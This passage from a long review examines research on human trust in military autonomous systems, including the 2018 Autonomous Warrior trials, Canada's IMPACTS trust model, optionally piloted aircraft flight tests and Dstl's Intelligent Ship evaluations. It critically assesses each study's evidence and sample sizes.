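The study's comparison of structures is stronger than its comparison of partners, because every participant worked under both structures. The comparison of partners used different people, about twelve in each group. With groups that small, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, roughly 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average member of one group ahead of almost nine-tenths of the other. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

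Moreover, a person played the machine partner, so it had human competence. The result shows that people can work well with such a partner when they take it for software. It does not show that the software of 2018 could have done the job. The gap in trust is more revealing, because a difference in intelligence cannot explain it. Participants may have trusted the partner less because they thought it was a machine, or because its messages were sparser. If the first explanation is right, a commander's staff could rely too little on a good system simply because it is a machine.

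Researchers use a hidden person so that they can learn what a good teammate would do before engineers have built one. Cooke, who studies teamwork at Arizona State University, argued in 2019 that the method lets the team's needs guide the development of autonomy, instead of leaving users to adapt to whatever engineers can build. In a simulated search and rescue task that Cooke described, a rescuer outside a damaged building has a map and exchanges text messages with a partner inside. Together they mark the positions of victims who need immediate help and any changes to the structure. The researchers vary whether the partner's explanations take account of what the rescuer knows, and measure trust, workload, situation awareness and performance. They can compare the two styles of explanation without first writing software that can produce either.

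Teams whose partner was real software have done less well in some respects. In 2018, Nathan McNeese, Cooke and colleagues reported on three-member crews flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft. The pilot was a computer model, an ordinary participant or an experienced experimenter. Crews with the computer pilot matched the ordinary human crews on overall performance but took longer to deal with targets, and crews with the experimenter beat both. The software was worse than a good human partner at offering information before anyone asked for it.

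More evidence has accumulated since Southsea. O'Neill and colleagues' review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* found 76 articles reporting empirical research on people and autonomous agents with distinct roles and a shared goal, but concluded that much less was known about how such teams succeed than about teams of people. Much of this evidence has the same limitation as the Air Force study, because it comes from experiments in which a person plays the machine. People forget messages or slow down when tired, whereas software can be right a thousand times and then misidentify an airliner with high confidence because the sensor data differ slightly from anything in its training. Participants who have learned when to trust a hidden colleague have had no practice with errors of that kind.

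## The five-nation command trial of 2018 and Canada's trust model

In November 2018, a month after the Southsea symposium, the five TTCP nations tested working software with military users at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay in Australia. The trials were one of three parts of an exercise called Autonomous Warrior 2018. The other two were an industry exhibition and an opportunity for the Australian navy and army to use uncrewed vehicles they already owned, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Autonomous Warrior 2018*. Australia's defence science organisation led the exercise. SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019) gives the trials' nickname as "The Wizard of Aus".

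The scientists wanted to reduce the number of people needed to run uncrewed vehicles. Dstl explained at the time that each system tended to need at least one person at its own purpose-built control station. The trials tested Allied IMPACT (AIM), a station from which one operator could direct aircraft, boats and ground vehicles together. It extended IMPACT, a control station that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had developed. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 100 scientists from eight laboratories took part and that AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations across all five countries.

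### One intruder, from detection to approval

An invented example shows how the parts fitted together. Suppose a small boat approaches the base at night and ignores a radio call. Each step in the example uses a component that the scientists have described.

The first report reaches the operator through text chat. A software agent turns it into a task, marked with icons, in an on-screen list called the Task Manager. The icons take the operator to the actions the task requires, and the list shows how urgent and how recent each task is and whether anyone has finished it, as Frost, Calhoun and colleagues (2019) describe in *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management*. Frost, Ruff and Behymer reported in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* that the first design made critical information too hard to reach.

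The operator then calls a play, a prepared tactic that the software fits to the vehicles available. For each task, the operator can choose anything from manual control to full automation (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021, *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*). To inspect the boat, the operator might name only the target and let the software propose a vehicle and route, or pick the vehicle and leave the route to the software. The station can present several courses of action and then shows how the chosen play is going. A separate Australian tool recommends where to look for threats, using intelligence reports and its own simulations of how an intruder might behave.

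COMPACT, British policy-management software descended from PACT, applies rules that people set in advance. A rule might keep uncrewed boats out of a channel that crewed ships are using, or require every aircraft to stay within radio range.

*Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative*, by an Australian and American team (Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues, 2018), describes what happened in AIM when an uncrewed aircraft was about to break a rule of the second kind. The aircraft was shadowing a suspect vessel and nearing the limit of its communications. A policy checker raised an alert, a plan monitor requested a communications relay, and a task manager called an automated play to provide one. The system then took another vehicle off a background job and sent it to relay the signals. All this happened autonomously, so an operator who looked back at the map a moment later would have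 found a vehicle missing from its post.

The Australian explanation software logs which component did what, and to which vehicle or piece of information. When the operator asks why the vehicle moved, the software works back through the log from that event and assembles an account, which a virtual human presents aloud alongside maps, images or video. Each part of the account has a stated relation to another, such as cause to effect, so the software can leave out what the operator already knows and the rest still makes sense.

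Because the account comes from a log, it should be accurate about the order in which the software acted, but it is less informative about whether the software was right. If a radar had put the suspect vessel in the wrong place, the operator would hear a correct account of how the system came to send an unnecessary relay. In the terms of the US Army's transparency model, the log gives the system's reasons but no measure of confidence.

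Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues suggest that the virtual human's manner could convey uncertainty, risk and urgency, and so help manage trust. This would work if the manner matched the quality of the evidence. A virtual human that looked reassuring while presenting a doubtful classification would raise the operator's trust without giving any reason for it.

If the boat turns out to be hostile and the operator considers using force, a Canadian aid called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement guides the crew through ten steps, from identifying a target to releasing a weapon. The crew must ask a higher authority for permission twice, first to use force at all and then, after planning the attack and estimating the harm to bystanders, to release the weapon. The authority, who in many operations would be the commander or someone acting for the commander, sees the checklists and can either approve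 the request or reject it and mark the missing items. In AIM, the aid tracked which vehicles the planner was considering and what each could do, and estimated collateral damage automatically.

Within one mission, AIM let its software move a relay vehicle without asking but required two human decisions and a completed checklist before a weapon could be used. The operator still had to judge whether the software's information about the boat was correct, since the relay, the explanation and the damage estimate all depended on it.

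### What the trials measured

Pongracic and colleagues describe two sets of trials. In six live trials, an experienced AIM operator ran real and simulated vehicles through scenarios involving smugglers, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base. Seven military experts from Australia, the UK, the US and Canada watched, commented and rated the system. In seven synthetic trials, the experts took turns operating the system. Each of these trials was a simulated hour with four types of event and 35 tasks.

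| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicles managed by one operator | 17, of which 6 were real |
| Mission completeness | More than 92% on average |
| Time to respond to an intruder | 100.5 ± 28.3 seconds |
| Time to answer a commander's question | 69 ± 45 seconds |
| Accuracy of those answers | More than 95% |
| Workload | Acceptable, with some less valuable tasks dropped |
| Situation awareness | High overall |
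| Trust and teaming | "Varied somewhat" |

By the formula for supervisory control, an operator who gives each of 17 vehicles half a minute in turn has to leave each one alone for eight minutes between turns. The synthetic hour had 35 tasks, or one every 103 seconds. An average response to an intruder took about that long, so it is not surprising that operators missed some tasks. If the completeness score counted every task equally, they missed fewer than three on average.

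The commander's questions were the part of the trial closest to actual command. Commanders got a correct answer from the operator in a little over a minute on average, but an answer one standard deviation slower took nearly two minutes (assuming that the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations). Errors would also add up over a long watch. At 95% accuracy, a commander who asked ten questions would get at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and would not know which answer was wrong.

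Pongracic and colleagues reported that trust ratings varied and gave two likely reasons, that the system was immature and that the experts didn't yet understand it. If AIM was immature and unreliable in places, experts who gave it low ratings were well calibrated, and the engineers should improve the system. If AIM worked but the experts didn't understand it, their low ratings pointed to future disuse, and the remedy is training. To tell these apart, the evaluators would have needed to compare each expert's trust with a record of where AIM succeeded and failed. One expert wanted more time with the system "to build proficiency and trust", which is compatible with either explanation.

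Seven raters were enough to establish that one person could run the combined system, and they were likely to encounter any serious fault in its design. If a flaw affects half of all users, the chance that none of seven will encounter it is less than 1%. The trials also showed that components from five countries could work together, which had been far from certain beforehand.

The ratings are much weaker evidence of how good AIM was. Six of the seven raters saw great value in the concept for future uncrewed operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people required. Even in a random sample of military users, six out of seven would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. The raters were also a selected group, and the scientists who ran the evaluation had built the system.

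A comparison would have helped more than extra raters. All seven experts thought AIM could shorten the response to new events, but nobody timed the same events on an existing control station or on AIM with its automated plays turned off, so it is unclear whether 100.5 seconds is fast or slow. If the plays saved a full minute, seven operators who each worked through the hour both ways would probably have been enough to show it, given how much their times varied. The order would have had to alternate between operators, because people get faster with practice.

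In the live trials, the experts judged the machine by watching a skilled operator use it, which is close to a commander's position. In the synthetic trials, they worked the controls themselves and depended on their own skill. Comparing each expert's trust in the two settings could have shown whether watching a skilled operator makes people trust a system more than using it does. The evaluators asked for trust ratings after each expert's turn at the controls and again at the end of the exercise, but not separately for what the experts had only watched.

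### Canada's IMPACTS model

*IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) sets out the trust model that came with the Canadian aid. The model lists seven qualities that a system must have to gain and keep its human partner's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Ming Hou and Geoffrey Ho worked at Defence Research and Development Canada, and David Dunwoody was in the Royal Canadian Air Force. Despite the similar name, the model is unrelated to the American IMPACT control station.

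Hou and colleagues start from the claim that people trust leaders for their capability and integrity. Autonomous systems are already more capable than their human partners in some areas, so the difficulty is giving a machine something like integrity. The seven qualities are meant to do that.

The aid dealt with a failure seen in earlier trials at the Canadian laboratory, where crews of uncrewed aircraft lost their shared picture of the mission while engaging a target, and the mission failed. Part of the difficulty was that engaging a target involves rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict and standing procedures, and the applicable ones change with the mission. For example, an aircraft watching a suspect's daily movements may have to break off to help troops under fire, which requires a different set of steps. The researchers analysed the crew's decisions, identified 19 points at which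 software could help, and used the seven qualities to design the aid.

| Quality | What the model asks of a system | How it appears in the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | It pursues the team's goal and makes its aim known | The display shows the next step as well as the current one |
| Measurability | People can observe and measure its behaviour | Different users have overlapping views that they can compare |
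| Performance | It is reliable, valid, dependable and predictable | It follows a consistent sequence and prevents engagement without permission |
| Adaptivity | It adjusts to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings | The checklist and the display change with the mission and the user's role |
| Communication | Information passes both ways, at the right time and in the right form | Requests, refusals and guidance pass between crew and authority |
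| Transparency | People can learn its goals, reasoning and expected results | The display shows why a step has stalled, with more detail on request |
| Security | It resists accidents and attacks | It blocks a strike that fails the checks and proposes an alternative |

The central feature is a "state board", a diagram of the whole procedure that uses colour to distinguish completed steps from those still to come. Everyone involved can see it. The pilot, the sensor operator and the authority also have their own views, and the experimenters' view can replay the mission afterwards.

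Some of the qualities fit the aid better than others. A shared board suits a crew that has lost its shared picture, while security is the weakest match. Blocking a strike that fails the checks protects against the crew's mistakes, but an attacker who falsified the data feeding the checks could make a forbidden strike pass. Hou and colleagues also argue that operators need to know how a security measure protects them, not how it works inside. This is sensible for encryption, but they apply it to the whole engagement process, including the damage estimate. An operator about to approve a strike has good reason to want to know how that estimate is produced, and meeting the model's own transparency requirement would provide that information.

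### What the experts thought of the aid

Four of the seven experts named it among AIM's three greatest strengths. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and others praised its logic, its ease of use and how it showed the status of an engagement.

In the formal questionnaire, the experts scored AIM from 1 to 7 on reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. This list differs from the seven qualities of the IMPACTS model, although both include security. The scores applied to AIM as a whole because, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, the exercise was too complex to score each component separately. For the aid, they quote the experts' comments instead. Those comments show that the aid impressed its users, but four votes out of seven are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

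The comments on reliability have the least support. The experts could judge whether the aid was clear and convenient, but they had no good way to judge how often it was wrong. Even if each of the seven experts had seen it handle ten engagements without a mistake, those 70 clean runs would still be compatible with an error in roughly one engagement in 25. That rate would be alarming in software that helps to decide whether a strike is lawful.

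One expert valued the aid because "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". This suggests a kind of trust closer to trust in a safety catch than in an adviser. A safety catch doesn't require anyone to accept a machine's opinion, and if it sticks, the crew usually loses time. Experts could well trust the aid in this role and still distrust its estimate of civilian harm.

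### Testing the model

Hou and colleagues say that the trial tested their model only indirectly and that the seven qualities still need validation. More data from the same design would not be enough, because the designers put all seven qualities into one aid. The experts liked the aid, but that result cannot show whether all seven qualities contributed to the experts' trust or only one did.

The qualities also overlap. Hou and colleagues credit the state board with communication, transparency and predictability, so approval from an expert who simply liked a clear diagram would count as evidence for all three.

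An experiment could separate the effects of the seven qualities by testing versions of the aid with some of them removed. Testing every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 versions. Eight well-chosen versions can be enough to estimate seven separate effects, so seven experts who spent an hour with each would need 56 hours in total. But this shorter design works only if the qualities do not depend on one another, and some clearly do. For example, a machine's intention cannot affect trust until the machine communicates it. Studying such combinations would require more versions or a shorter list of qualities.

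Existing cases count against the model's claim that a system "must" have the seven qualities to gain trust. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had failed, and people have trusted many machines that lacked several of the qualities. The claim is more plausible if it means that a system needs the qualities to deserve trust. But favourable ratings are then the wrong evidence for it, because they measure whether people trust a system, not whether it is trustworthy.

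This matters because an aid can become less useful as people trust it more. Suppose that an operator working alone misses one forbidden strike in ten, and the aid's automatic check misses one in twenty. If both check every strike and their errors are independent, they miss one forbidden strike in 200. If the operator trusts the aid enough to stop checking, one in twenty gets through. That is half as many as with no aid but ten times as many as when both check, and the operator's trust ratings would be higher than before. An expert at Jervis Bay said that the aid took a lot of stress away from the operator, which could be because it was well designed or because the operator had stopped checking.

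Researchers outside the military programmes have several names for a better target, including appropriate, warranted and justified trust, which *A Systematic Review* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers. *Active trust management for successful human-robot teaming* proposes "trust satisficing", in which a team keeps trust sufficient for the task rather than trying to raise it without limit. These targets would change how designers read the Jervis Bay ratings. A rise from 5 to 6 on the questionnaire would be an improvement only if the system had become more reliable or the experts had been underrating it.

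The Canadian model does consider calibration. Hou and colleagues mention over-trust and recommend measuring trust in real time so that people and machines can adjust to each other. But their account of trust repair shows how easily calibrating trust can be confused with increasing it. They suggest that after a mistake, a system could communicate more often, give more detailed feedback, change its detection thresholds or use more accurate algorithms. Better algorithms make the system deserve more trust, but more frequent messages may only make people feel better about it, unless the messages help them see when it will fail again.

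Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, shifted the emphasis to calibration, making the seven qualities requirements for a system that continuously evaluates and calibrates the trust between person and machine. Hou calls the new version IMPACTS homeostasis, after the way a living body keeps its temperature steady. The model compares a person's trust with a threshold that changes with the situation. The person lets the machine carry on when trust is above the threshold and steps in when it is below.

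### Trust over the course of a flight

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) made the first detailed application of the model to real operations in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, which reviews flight tests by Ribbit, a Toronto company that develops software for autonomous flight. An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board, and Ribbit's was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the strongest the aircraft had been shown to handle. A safety pilot on board, or a pilot on the ground during remotely supervised flights, could disengage the software and take control.

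The flights had not been planned as a study of trust. Afterwards, three test engineers and two test pilots who had taken part reviewed synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They then estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

During taxiing, the threshold was very low, because the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. During take-off it rose with speed, vibration and the number of things to watch, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. A sudden nose dip just after lift-off caused distrust even when it was safe. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell again. It was highest during landing, when the aircraft had to lose energy precisely while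 close to the ground.

The crew's trust grew slowly in cruise, as they watched the software fly more smoothly and hold its course more accurately than the test pilot every time, hour after hour. Their experience with ordinary autopilots probably helped too, although it may also have raised their expectations and so their threshold for trusting the software.

Two of the findings directly concern calibration. To measure how the aircraft responded, the crews sometimes had to rock it back and forth at increasing speed. The pilots accepted stronger movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew that the software had finer control. They trusted it too little, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeling of control and the physical stress of the motion were responsible. During taxiing, pilots sometimes took over only because the software drove more gently than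 they liked, although it was driving as the engineers had designed it to.

The threshold helps explain why people override systems they trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 for a whole flight, while the threshold is 0.2 on the taxiway, 0.5 in cruise and 0.8 on final approach. The pilot takes over for the landing because the threshold now exceeds their trust, which hasn't changed. An evaluator who counted interventions would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen. Treating every accepted recommendation as a sign of trust is the same error.

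However, the method makes the model hard to refute. The participants worked out their trust and their threshold partly from when they had disengaged the software and how they had held their hands. The model then attributes the disengagement to trust being below the threshold. A single intervention is consistent with any pair of values in which the threshold is higher than trust. In the taxiing example, the researchers represent the pilot's impatience as a rise in the threshold, but someone in a hurry has not become more doubtful of the machine. If a threshold can rise for any reason that leads a person to step in, the model will fit every intervention and so cannot predict when one will happen.

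Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants reported their trust after the event and that models built from lists of factors cannot yet give detailed numerical predictions. There were only five participants, all from the crews that had run the tests, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit. The developers had considered all seven IMPACTS qualities while building the software, so the flights cannot separate the effects of those qualities any better than the exercise at Jervis Bay could.

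The study partly addresses the objection about gaining trust. Wang and colleagues recognise that a fall in trust, or a rise in the threshold, can be right for the circumstances, and for cruise they have a measure of the software's performance to compare with the crew's opinion. As a next step, they propose defining numerical measures of trust and testing them during specific manoeuvres that crews can repeat under controlled conditions.

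Such tests would also need to include people on the ground. Much of what raised the pilots' threshold was physical sensation, such as vibration, acceleration and the pitch of the nose. An operator watching 17 vehicles on a map at a station like AIM feels none of this. The operator may be less likely to override software that is working well during a rough but safe manoeuvre, but also slower to notice a manoeuvre that is about to go wrong.

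## Dstl's studies of initial trust, teamwork and shipboard command

The crews in the Canadian flight tests built up their trust over many hours in the air. A staff officer who joins a headquarters may get a recommendation from an unfamiliar AI system on the first morning and have to decide at once whether to act on it, relying on what other people say about the system. Researchers call trust at this stage initial trust.

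### Trust before any experience

The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour helps to separate the reasons an officer might follow an AI adviser. In this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them, and how far they feel able to carry it out. An officer might therefore follow the adviser because it seems likely to be right, which is trust as Lee and See defined it. The officer might also follow it without trust in this sense, because the commander plainly expects it or because following it is easy.

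An experiment could isolate the effect of reputation by randomly assigning each officer to hear good or bad reports of the same AI system. Otherwise, sceptical officers may seek out bad reports, making it hard to tell whether the reports caused their scepticism.

If half of the 300 students on a staff course took part in an experiment and were randomly split into two equal groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. A difference of that size puts the average member of one group ahead of about two-thirds of the other. If only one in five students took part, the experiment would be likely to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

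The choice of task would matter too. Officers of any branch could weigh an AI system's advice on whom to hire, so differences in operational experience would not distort the results. But a recruiter has days to think, can interview the candidate and faces no opponent trying to fool the software. An effect of reputation found in hiring decisions might be weaker or stronger in a headquarters under attack.

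### Measuring the team instead of the attitude

Some Dstl researchers preferred to measure a system's reliability and people's use of it rather than trust itself. Their reasoning follows Parasuraman's remark that trust lies between reliability and use. An evaluator can measure reliability from a record of the machine's errors and use from a record of the operator's actions, even if the operator cannot describe their own attitude. What operators say can also differ widely from what they do. In the naval trial of 1993, most operators said they often asked for explanations, but the logs showed that they rarely did.

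If operators use a reliable aid too little, this method lets researchers see the disuse in the records but not its cause, which might be distrust, a clumsy interface or an order from above. To find the cause, researchers still have to ask the operators.

Dstl's REMEDE protocol (recognition, evaluation, mitigation, execution, dialogue and effects) examines how a person and a machine handle a decision together. If, for example, an aircraft turned towards a warship and stopped answering its radio, the ship's software and its air-warfare officer might divide the work as follows.

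| Part of the decision | What the evaluator looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Who noticed, and how soon | The software flags the turn six seconds before the officer sees it |
| Evaluation | Who judged what it meant, and how well | The software rates the aircraft hostile, but the officer knows that an airliner with radio trouble is due on that route |
| Mitigation | What the team considered doing about the risk | The software proposes turning the ship to bring its missiles to bear, and the officer proposes a warning on another frequency |
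| Execution | Who acted | The officer sends the warning while the software turns the ship |
| Dialogue | What each told the other | The officer enters the airliner's details, and the software lowers its rating |
| Effects | What came of it | The aircraft replies and turns away |

In this case the officer should rely on the software to notice things but be slower to accept its judgement of what they mean. A single trust rating at the end of the watch would have averaged the officer's trust in these two abilities. The protocol also guards against judging a team by its results alone. If the officer had never entered the airliner's details, the aircraft might still have turned away, and the effects would have looked just as good.

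A second set of Dstl measures, CAPTEAM, covers a team's adaptability, which a single decision can't show. If a data link fails an hour after the decision and the software loses half its radar picture, an adaptable team gives the job of noticing back to the officer and drops another task to make time for it. A team that keeps the same division of work may have performed excellently until then. The US Air Force experiment at Southsea compared two fixed divisions of work, so it could not have detected this difference.

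### Intelligent Ship: the agents and the officers

In its Intelligent Ship project, Dstl put naval officers in charge of a simulated ship with many AI agents and used a standard questionnaire to ask them about trust. The project ran in three phases and looked ahead to warships of the 2040s. Cox (2021), in *The UK's Intelligent Ship Project*, described it as "revolution not evolution". The project aimed to improve decisions, not to cut the crew, although its managers expected smaller crews to follow if such systems matured and people came to trust them.

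In the first phase, which ended in November 2020, small and large companies in a government competition built agents, including a damage-control planner and a virtual persona for the ship. The contractor CGI built the Intelligent Ship AI Network, a software framework that passes data between agents written by different firms. When an agent needs information, such as a prediction of a submarine's position, it sends a request to the network, which selects another agent to answer. Engineers can therefore replace one agent without rewriting the others.

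The second phase, which finished in March 2022, connected the parts and put officers in charge of them. Ten agents came from a second competition. Dstl added SYCOIEA, an existing research tool that assesses threats and recommends a response. Depending on the mode, the operator can accept or veto the recommendation. The project coined the term "agent for decision making" for any group of agents, with or without people, that must decide together. Tate, Purvis and colleagues describe four such groups in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*.

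| Decision | Agents involved | Officers involved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route into the area | KNOT reads the written orders, GALILEO splits the mission into tasks, AFPO tests plans against predicted movements, TACNAV handles navigation, ACE handles power and propulsion | Commanding officer |
| Keeping to the route or changing it | TACNAV, AFPO, ACE and SYCOIEA, with a shared display called IRIS | Officer of the watch |
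| Fighting an outside threat | SYCOIEA, TACNAV and Red Mirror, which predicts the opponent's next move | Air-warfare officer and principal warfare officer |
| Fighting fire and flood on board | IBIS, which ranks repairs, with SYCOIEA, TACNAV and ACE | Principal warfare officer and marine engineering officer |

The agents could give conflicting advice. SYCOIEA might advise turning the ship to give a weapon a clear line to its target, while TACNAV might advise holding course to avoid a collision. Another agent, CIAO, arbitrated and recommended one course.

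Dstl held four evaluation events at its Command Lab, a simulated operations room near Portsmouth. Each event connected more agents and used more operators than the one before. The operators were a small group of experienced naval officers who served as military advisers to Dstl, and they took the five roles in the table. In *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, Cooke and Tate (2023) do not say how many there were, but they warn that younger and more digitally literate officers might have reacted differently. The scenario was a blockade of a busy strait, represented by the English Channel, and the simulated ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information. After the second event, the team cut the scenario into vignettes of about half an hour because a single fault could spoil a longer run.

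The evaluators chose not to compare the new system with a present-day warship. Officers know their current systems so well that they might have judged the agents only by how closely they matched current practice. The agents were also new, some less than two years old, and the navy might recruit different kinds of people for a ship of the 2040s. These are good reasons, but without a comparison the project could not show that the agents helped anybody command a ship better.

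### Connected agents against separate ones

The evaluators compared two ways of arranging the same agents. In the first, each agent advised its own officer, and officers carried information from one agent to another. In the second, the agents exchanged information directly and gave the officers a joint result.

The final event had five runs, covering two sets of mission events with the agents either connected or separate. After each vignette, the officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust. The trust questionnaire, by the German researcher Moritz Körber, has 19 statements, such as "The system reacts unpredictably", grouped into six scales: reliability, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general propensity to trust, and trust in the system itself.

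Officers felt less hurried when the agents were connected, and possibly under less mental strain, particularly in air defence and damage control. But in the planning and transit events, connecting the agents lowered the officers' situation awareness and trust. The published accounts give the direction of these effects but not the scores, and describe them as "potentially significant" and "indicative".

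A hypothetical calculation shows why less work and less awareness might go together. Suppose KNOT reads the orders, AFPO plans from KNOT's reading, and TACNAV draws a route from the plan. Suppose also that each is right 95% of the time and that an error by any of them spoils the route. If an officer carries each result to the next agent and catches half the errors, the route is right about 93% of the time. If the agents pass results directly and the officer sees only the route, the officer can still catch half of TACNAV's errors but cannot see errors by KNOT or AFPO, and the route is right about 88% of the time. The officer has less to do, but the share of bad routes rises from about 7% to 12%, so trusting the system less would be reasonable.

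Practice is another possible explanation, because in the planning and transit events officers used the connected agents first and the separate ones afterwards. Cooke and Tate acknowledge that this could account for the lower awareness with the connected agents, and it could equally account for the lower trust. It would not explain the lower workload, since people usually find a task less rushed the second time, yet the officers felt less rushed with the connected agents. If the air-defence runs followed the same order, the lower workload is the most believable of the results.

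Tate and colleagues describe the trust result as a fall in trust in the system, while Cooke and Tate describe it as a fall in propensity to trust. The propensity scale measures attitudes to machines in general, with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". Connecting some agents in a laboratory should hardly change those attitudes. The officers may have read the general statements as questions about the system in front of them, or the change may be due to chance. There were six measures of workload, one of awareness and six of trust. If these are independent, there is about an even chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold.

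The lack of a working dashboard may also have reduced the officers' trust at the final event. In the first two events, many automatic processes gave no sign that they had started, so the officers kept talking to each other to check that the system was doing what they had asked. CGI built a dashboard to show when processes had started, but at the final event the servers could not run it alongside the agents. Voice traffic also generally fell when the agents were connected, so the officers had less of the talk they had used to reassure themselves. A repeat with the dashboard working might find no loss of trust.

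The individual agents affected ratings on all six trust scales, and they made more difference than how the engineers connected them. Some agents scored consistently well, while others scored low or divided opinion. Some had begun as fully automatic products, and their makers added a screen for the officer late in development. ACE, for example, came from Rolls-Royce's work on crewless ships. But officers never swapped roles, and each used only the one to three agents for their job, so a low score for a damage-control tool could mean that the tool was poor or that the marine engineer rated harshly.

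The teams also had only two weeks per event to finish connecting the agents, remove faults, train the officers and run the evaluation. Most officers first saw the agents in that training, so their ratings were close to a measure of initial trust. What they had heard about the agents beforehand may have influenced those ratings.

In a further test, Blue Mirror, a version of Red Mirror, tried to predict the ship's next change of course from what an enemy could see. It was right about 50% of the time when it had to name a sector of 10 degrees and 90% when the sector was 40 degrees wide, compared with about 3% and 11% for random guessing. TACNAV was following the international rules for avoiding collisions, which exist to make ships predictable, so the result is less surprising. It still exposes a conflict in the usual advice on trust. Predictability, which the Canadian model includes under performance,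 helps a crew know when to rely on a system, but in wartime it may also let the enemy foresee the ship's moves. Officers can predict the ship better than the enemy only if they have information the enemy lacks, such as the aim the software is working towards.

### What the third phase changed

Cooke and Tate recommended that the next phase use a narrower system designed around a specific task and its operators. They also wanted tests with many threats, deliberately broken components and realistic data. All testing so far had used clean simulated data, which made the agents' performance, and any trust based on it, hard to apply to a real ship.

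The third phase concentrated on defence against aircraft and missiles. The designers listed what air defence requires and drew up a new team of people and agents from that list, without regard to existing ranks. In the second phase, the officers had kept their existing jobs and received whatever agents the competition had produced. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) describes the new design and its lessons but reports no ratings from officers who operated it, so the second phase's open questions about awareness and trust remained unanswered.

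The new design sorted decisions into those a machine makes, those a person and a machine make together, and those a person makes with software support. The right category depends on the time available, the risk and the complexity. For example, people have time to discuss an unidentified aircraft ten minutes away, but not a missile ten seconds away. The designers worked through an air-defence scenario and marked its "hot spots", the moments when speed or complexity would strain the people most.

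PACT rested on the same idea, but its pilots fixed the machine's authority in advance. Tate and Cooke suggest that the division could shift during an operation as workload, threat and the operators' trust in the automation change. Letting trust decide how much authority the machine gets is risky, because officers who trust a system too much would hand it more decisions, see less of how it reaches them and have fewer chances to find out that their trust was misplaced. As a partial remedy, Tate and Cooke propose that operators sometimes take manual control in peacetime to keep their skills and learn the automation's limits. They also want a clear policy on who may change the division and when, and compare the problem with driver-assistance systems in cars, whose drivers need to know at every moment what they are responsible for.

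Arbitration between agents also received more attention in the third phase. In the second, only navigation had offered rival recommendations, because most areas had a single agent. The designers now imagined arbitrators at several levels, with one at the top to manage the others, and considered which technique would suit each. Fixed rules are easy to explain but cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training CIAO relied on, can handle more complicated choices, but officers will find its reasoning harder to follow.

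An arbitrator can also remove information that a commander needs. When two agents that usually agree recommend opposite courses, it is a sign that the situation is unusual and that neither deserves its normal level of trust. A commander who sees only the winning recommendation would miss that sign. Tate and Cooke define arbitration as resolving conflicts "in an explainable way". An arbitrator that reported the conflict along with its choice would meet that definition better than one that explained only the choice.

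Officers lost trust and awareness when an agent displayed nothing and they could not tell whether it had failed to find an answer or was still calculating. A line of text saying which would solve this. The designers also proposed adding a software "teammate" to manage the whole team. It would allocate tasks, keep the officers informed and help them match their trust to the evidence. To do this, it would need to assess how far each agent deserves trust under current conditions, the same difficulty HFM-247 met when it recommended continuous calibration.

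Finally, Tate and Cooke argued that crews and agents should train together, so that people learn an agent's limits while the agent learns from their responses. Warships seldom meet the most dangerous threats, so an agent will have little real experience of the situations in which its advice matters most. Pooling experience from other ships or allied navies could only partly fill the gap. Simulation would have to provide much of the remaining experience, and the crew's trust would then depend on the quality of the simulation.

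### Delegating triage to a machine

Defence Online (2026) reported that Dstl has since worked with DARPA, the US defence research agency, to study whether military medics would delegate triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, to an AI system. The study uses equipment and methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme to look for the technical and psychological thresholds at which medics would do so.

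Delegating to a system is a way of using it, so the question suits Dstl's habit of recording what people do. Reliability is harder to establish for triage than for radar contacts. An aircraft turns out to be hostile or harmless, but two experienced medics may disagree about which of two casualties should go first, and the death of the one who waited does not prove that the choice was wrong. Without an agreed right answer, an evaluator cannot compare trust with an accuracy score and needs another standard, such as how closely the system's choices resemble those of medics whom their colleagues trust. That standard would include the medics' mistakes, and a medic might trust a machine that shared those mistakes more readily than one that did not.

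## From trust to meaningful human control, 2018–2026

Trusting a system exactly as much as it deserves does not by itself give a person real control over what it does. Whoever approves the system's actions also needs time to consider them, enough knowledge to find fault with them and the authority to stop them. In the late 2010s, researchers in the HFM panel's network began to study these conditions as "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised by Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons.

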